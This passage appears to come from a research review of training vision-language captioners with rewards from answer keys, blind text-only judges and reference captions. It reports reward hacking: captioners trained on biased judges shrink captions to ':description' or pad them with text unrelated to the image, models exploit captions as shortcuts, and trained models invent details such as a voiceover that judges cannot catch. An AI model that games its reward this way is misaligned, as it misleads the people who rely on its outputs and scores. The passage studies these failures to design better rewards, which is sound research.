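In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a control that the debate experiment lacks. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward depended on whether the answer matched the known correct one and on the format of the response, not on a judge's verdict.

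The researchers trained one version of the model with the real images and another with text derived from them. They trained two more without visual information, one with no image and the other with a plain gray canvas. They then tested every version with the real images. The untrained model scored 17.5 percent.

| What accompanied the training questions | Gain in points | Share of the real-image gain |
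|---|---|---|
| Real image | 23.8 | 100% |
| Text derived from the image | 17.1 | 72% |
| No image | 13.7 | 57% |
| Gray canvas | 12.5 | 52% |

For the 7-billion-parameter version, training with gray canvases recovered 78 percent of the gain. A model can therefore improve substantially on a visual benchmark without learning anything from images. Learning to format answers properly does not explain this, because training without visual information still recovered just over half of the gain on the 497 questions where the untrained 3B model had already given a readable answer.

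The models used images during the test, since no version gained more than 5 points without them. Training on text alone apparently made the models better at solving problems with what they could already see. Removing the image at test time therefore cannot show what a model learned from images during training.

The same control would be easy to apply to the debate traces. Researchers could train Adhikari and Lapata's models to produce the traces from the question and a gray canvas, then test them with real images. If most of the gain survived, the models would have learned reasoning or answering habits from the traces. The shares that Ye and colleagues measured may not carry over, because the debate experiment trained models to imitate explanations and used different questions.

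Scores can rise even when visual skill declines. In two longer runs with real images, the 3B model's geometry score rose from 17.5 percent to 43.6 and 45.3 percent. But its score fell from 45.5 percent before training to about 41 percent on a separate test, which required it to find a named point in each of two plots and read a coordinate correctly in both.

Ye and colleagues then designed questions that a model could not answer without looking at the image. A typical question asks for the $x$-coordinate of the lowest point in a plot without naming the point, so the 7B model has to find the point before it can read the value. Training raised the model's accuracy from 42.5 to 87.5 percent on plots with 20 points, more than in any plot it had trained on. Training on the same questions with gray canvases in place of the plots brought essentially no gain.

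The model improved much less when each training prompt included a caption of the image. It still earned nearly the full reward, because it could read the answer in the caption. But when the researchers tested it with the image alone, it had gained only 12.0 points, compared with 32.3 after the same amount of training without captions. Showing the model a blind judge's description of the image during training would risk creating the same shortcut.

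When only a third of the training questions required looking, the model still achieved more than 80 percent of the gain at finding points. It also kept its accuracy on ordinary visual questions, which fell when the researchers trained it on plots alone.

### Rewarding a caption for the questions it answers

*CapRL* (Xing, Dong and colleagues, 2025) turned a test much like CaptionQA into a reward. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrote multiple-choice questions and answers about each image. Qwen2.5-VL-3B then tried each question with and without the image, and the researchers kept only the questions it got right with the image and wrong without it. This left about 75,000 images with questions.

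During training, the captioner writes several captions of an image. A text-only reader, Qwen2.5-3B, answers questions from each caption, with the options in a new order each time. The caption's reward is the share of answers that match the key:

$$R(c) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{reader}(c, q_k) = a_k\right],$$

where $c$ is the caption, $q_k$ a question and $a_k$ its recorded answer. Training then makes captions that beat the average for their image more likely, and the others less likely.

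The reader never decides whether a caption is true. If the photograph shows a red frisbee and the caption calls it blue, the reader will probably choose blue, which doesn't match the known answer, and the caption will lose reward however convincing it sounds. A blind judge asked to rate the caption would have no evidence that the color was wrong. The known answer supplies information about the image independently of the caption.

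Xing and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B this way and tested its captions by having a text-only model use them to answer questions from 11 benchmarks. The average score rose from 39.9 to 48.3 percent, matching captions from the 72-billion-parameter model. The score on InfoVQA, which asks about infographics, rose from 40.2 to 64.8 percent.

The test used a fine-tuned version of the reader that had supplied the reward, so the captioner may have learned to write in a way that suits this reader. A different test makes that explanation less likely. Xing and colleagues trained new vision-language models on the captions and compared them with models trained on captions of the same images from two existing datasets. The models trained on the new captions scored an average of 2.0 and 2.8 points higher across 12 benchmarks.

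The captioner probably improved mainly by describing more of what it could already recognize in the images. It was trained from the same model that screened the questions, and that model had answered every question correctly from the image before training. Fuller captions still help with blind judging, since the judge has only the text.

### Rewarding a caption for pleasing a judge

Xing and colleagues also trained captioners on the verdicts of two judges. Both judges could see the image, but the captioners still learned to get favorable verdicts without describing it well. One judge was biased toward short captions, and the captions shrank until they contained only ":description". The average test score fell to 38.4 percent, below its starting level.

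The other judge preferred long captions, much as judges with informativeness bias prefer detailed answers. In response, the captioner wrote long passages unrelated to the image. Its average score still rose to 42.5 percent, about 6 points below that of the captioner trained on known answers.

Xing and colleagues conclude that rewards from such judges are "fundamentally unreliable", but both judges had only 3 billion parameters. The difference was smaller in the project's later work on video, where a 4-billion-parameter judge raised the average score from 41.2 to 44.7 percent and known answers raised it to 47.5. A judge's verdicts can evidently be a useful reward for a while, but the captioner's progress then depends on the judge's biases as well as on the image.

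### What a captioner can still exploit

In CapRL, Qwen2.5-VL-72B writes the answer key in advance. If it misreads an image, a truthful caption loses reward. The screening step removes such a question if the smaller model disagrees with the key, but keeps it if both models make the same mistake.

The reward also encourages guessing. If the caption says nothing about a question with four options, a reader that chooses at random is right a quarter of the time. Suppose the captioner states a guess that is right with probability $q$ and the reader follows it. Stating the guess pays whenever

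$$q > \frac{1}{4}.$$

A guess that is wrong 70 percent of the time would still raise the expected reward from 0.25 to 0.30. If the reader could abstain for partial credit, the captioner would need to be more confident before a guess raised its expected reward. With a credit of 0.6, for example, it would gain only by stating facts it was at least 60 percent sure of.

The reward does not penalize false details that no question covers. The captioner does not see the questions, so its best strategy is to mention as much as possible. Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) observed this when they extended the method to video in *CapRL++*. Captions kept getting longer during training, and more than 30 percent hit the length limit and were cut off. Yang and colleagues therefore added a length reward, which is highest for captions of up to 2,048 tokens and falls to zero at 3,072.

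CapRL++ also differs from the original in how it trains the captioner and writes the questions. It trains on images before video, and it uses two models, Qwen3-VL-235B and Gemini 3 Flash, to write the questions, which makes the answer key less dependent on one model's mistakes. Some questions are about when an event happens. The captioner also earns a reward for timestamps that are valid and in chronological order. Invented times can pass this format check, so only the questions test whether the times are right.

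Tests of the video captions show both a benefit and a drawback of this reward. Recall is the share of details in a reference caption that the new caption covers, and precision is the share of the new caption's statements that a model judge accepts as correct. The table shows both percentages for Qwen3-VL-4B before and after training.

| Test | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
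|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-1K | 33.4 | 45.4 | 89.4 | 82.3 |
| CaReBench, actions | 23.9 | 40.6 | 81.5 | 70.5 |
| CaReBench, objects | 29.9 | 54.8 | 80.3 | 70.6 |

On CaReBench, the captions covered far more, but the share of statements that failed the check rose from about 19 percent to 29 percent. Yang and colleagues attribute the increase partly to correct details that were missing from the references, and acknowledge occasional hallucinations. Coverage can also rise without a loss of precision. On an image benchmark, their captioner's coverage score rose from 59.3 to 73.7, while factuality barely changed, from 79.3 to 80.5.

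These results are mixed for a blind judge, because a more complete description leaves fewer gaps, but each misreport does more harm than an omission. A describer trained this way would need a separate check on the statements the questions did not cover.

### When a text-only model chooses between descriptions

Mim, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Unimodal Language Agent Provide Preferences to Tune a Multimodal Vision-Language Model?*, used a text-only model to improve descriptions of short clips from television comedies. The task was to tell whether a character's line was sarcastic. The video model LLaVA-Video described each clip in response to five different prompts. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 read each description with the dialogue and rated how likely the line was to be sarcastic, from 1 to 10.

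The researchers then paired the highest-rated and lowest-rated descriptions of each clip and trained the video model to favour one over the other, using direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from such pairs. They call the main version of the experiment "Without GT" (without ground truth) because the text-only model never saw the correct label. But they used the label to choose the preferred description, which was the highest-rated one if the line was sarcastic and the lowest-rated one otherwise. The reward thus came from a known answer, as in CapRL, although the paper presents it as the text-only model's feedback.

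In another version, the text-only model was given the label and rated how helpful each description was for predicting it, and these ratings determined which description won. The two kinds of reward can therefore be compared on the same clips. With descriptions from the untrained video model, the text-only model classified 52.9 percent of the test clips correctly. Training the video model on the ratings raised this to 58.7 percent, and training it on the scores combined with the labels raised it to 66.9 percent.

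With the dialogue alone, the judge got 61.2 percent of the 139 test clips right. The best descriptions raised that by only 8 clips, which could be chance. Mim and colleagues tested five other text-only models. Training made the descriptions more useful to all five, but the strongest, Llama 3.3 70B, did best with no descriptions, scoring 71.9 percent compared with 66.2 percent with them.

The trained video model also invented details. It received only eight silent frames from each clip, yet some of its descriptions mentioned a voiceover. As a rough measure of this, Mim and colleagues counted the word "voice". It never appeared in the untrained model's descriptions, but it appeared 5 times after training with the labels and 34 times after training on the text-only model's judgments. One of the five original prompts had asked about the speakers' tone of voice, which may have encouraged the inventions.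 The text-only model could not detect them, and a description of a mocking tone is a helpful clue to sarcasm even if the tone is invented.

In a study, 20 people preferred the same description as the text-only model in 64.6 percent of 240 comparisons. They read the dialogue and two descriptions of each scene, so their agreement with the model shows that people find the same descriptions useful, but not that the descriptions are true. Mim and colleagues caution that their method may not work for counting or recognising objects, which require checking the image.

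### Treating a reference caption as fallible

A developer can also compare a new caption with an existing one instead of asking questions. *VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the existing caption a "witness" because it may omit things or get them wrong. Its reward model looks for details in the existing caption that the new one omits or contradicts, then checks each against the image. If the image shows that the existing caption is wrong about a detail, the new caption loses no reward for the difference. The reward combines scores for correctness, completeness and, with a very small weight, writing quality.

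The reference does not have to be complete to expose mistakes. Suppose a scene has $N$ facts, the reference mentions $m$ of them at random and the new caption gets $k$ facts wrong. The chance that the reference misses every error is

$$\prod_{j=0}^{k-1}\frac{N-m-j}{N-j}.$$

If a reference mentions a random 20 of 100 facts, three errors all go undetected about half the time, but ten all go undetected less than 10 percent of the time. The same arithmetic applies to CapRL if its questions cover facts at random. In practice, both references and questions tend to concentrate on prominent objects, so a captioner could learn to describe these accurately and the background less accurately.

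VCap's judge sees the image, but Lu and colleagues also trained a captioner with a blind judge, a reward model that compared two captions without the image. The table gives average scores on two captioning benchmarks for Qwen3-VL-8B.

| What the reward model received | CapMAS | DecapBench |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 77.91 | 69.17 |
| New caption and image | 77.65 | 69.52 |
| New caption and reference caption | 81.04 | 71.66 |
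| New caption, reference caption and image | 81.52 | 73.32 |

The blind judge with a reference produced 87 percent of the full reward's gain on CapMAS and 60 percent on DecapBench. The sighted judge without a reference produced almost no gain. This is the best evidence here that a blind judge can provide a useful training signal, and it suggests that giving the judge a second description of the image can matter more than showing it the image. On DecapBench, the blind judge fell short mainly on coverage. The full reward raised recall by 3.2 points and precision by 5.1, while the blind version raised recall by 0.8 and precision by 4.1.

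Even with the image, the reward matched people's choice of the better of two captions in only 61.1 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Lu and colleagues then had the trained captioner write new reference captions and used them to train the original model again. The averages rose again, to 83.53 on CapMAS and 73.67 on DecapBench. They tested the blind judge only with the first set of references, which came from an existing captioner. Using a blind judge in the second round would be riskier, because the new references would contain the trained captioner's mistakes, and a judge that can't see the image would reward the next captioner for repeating them.
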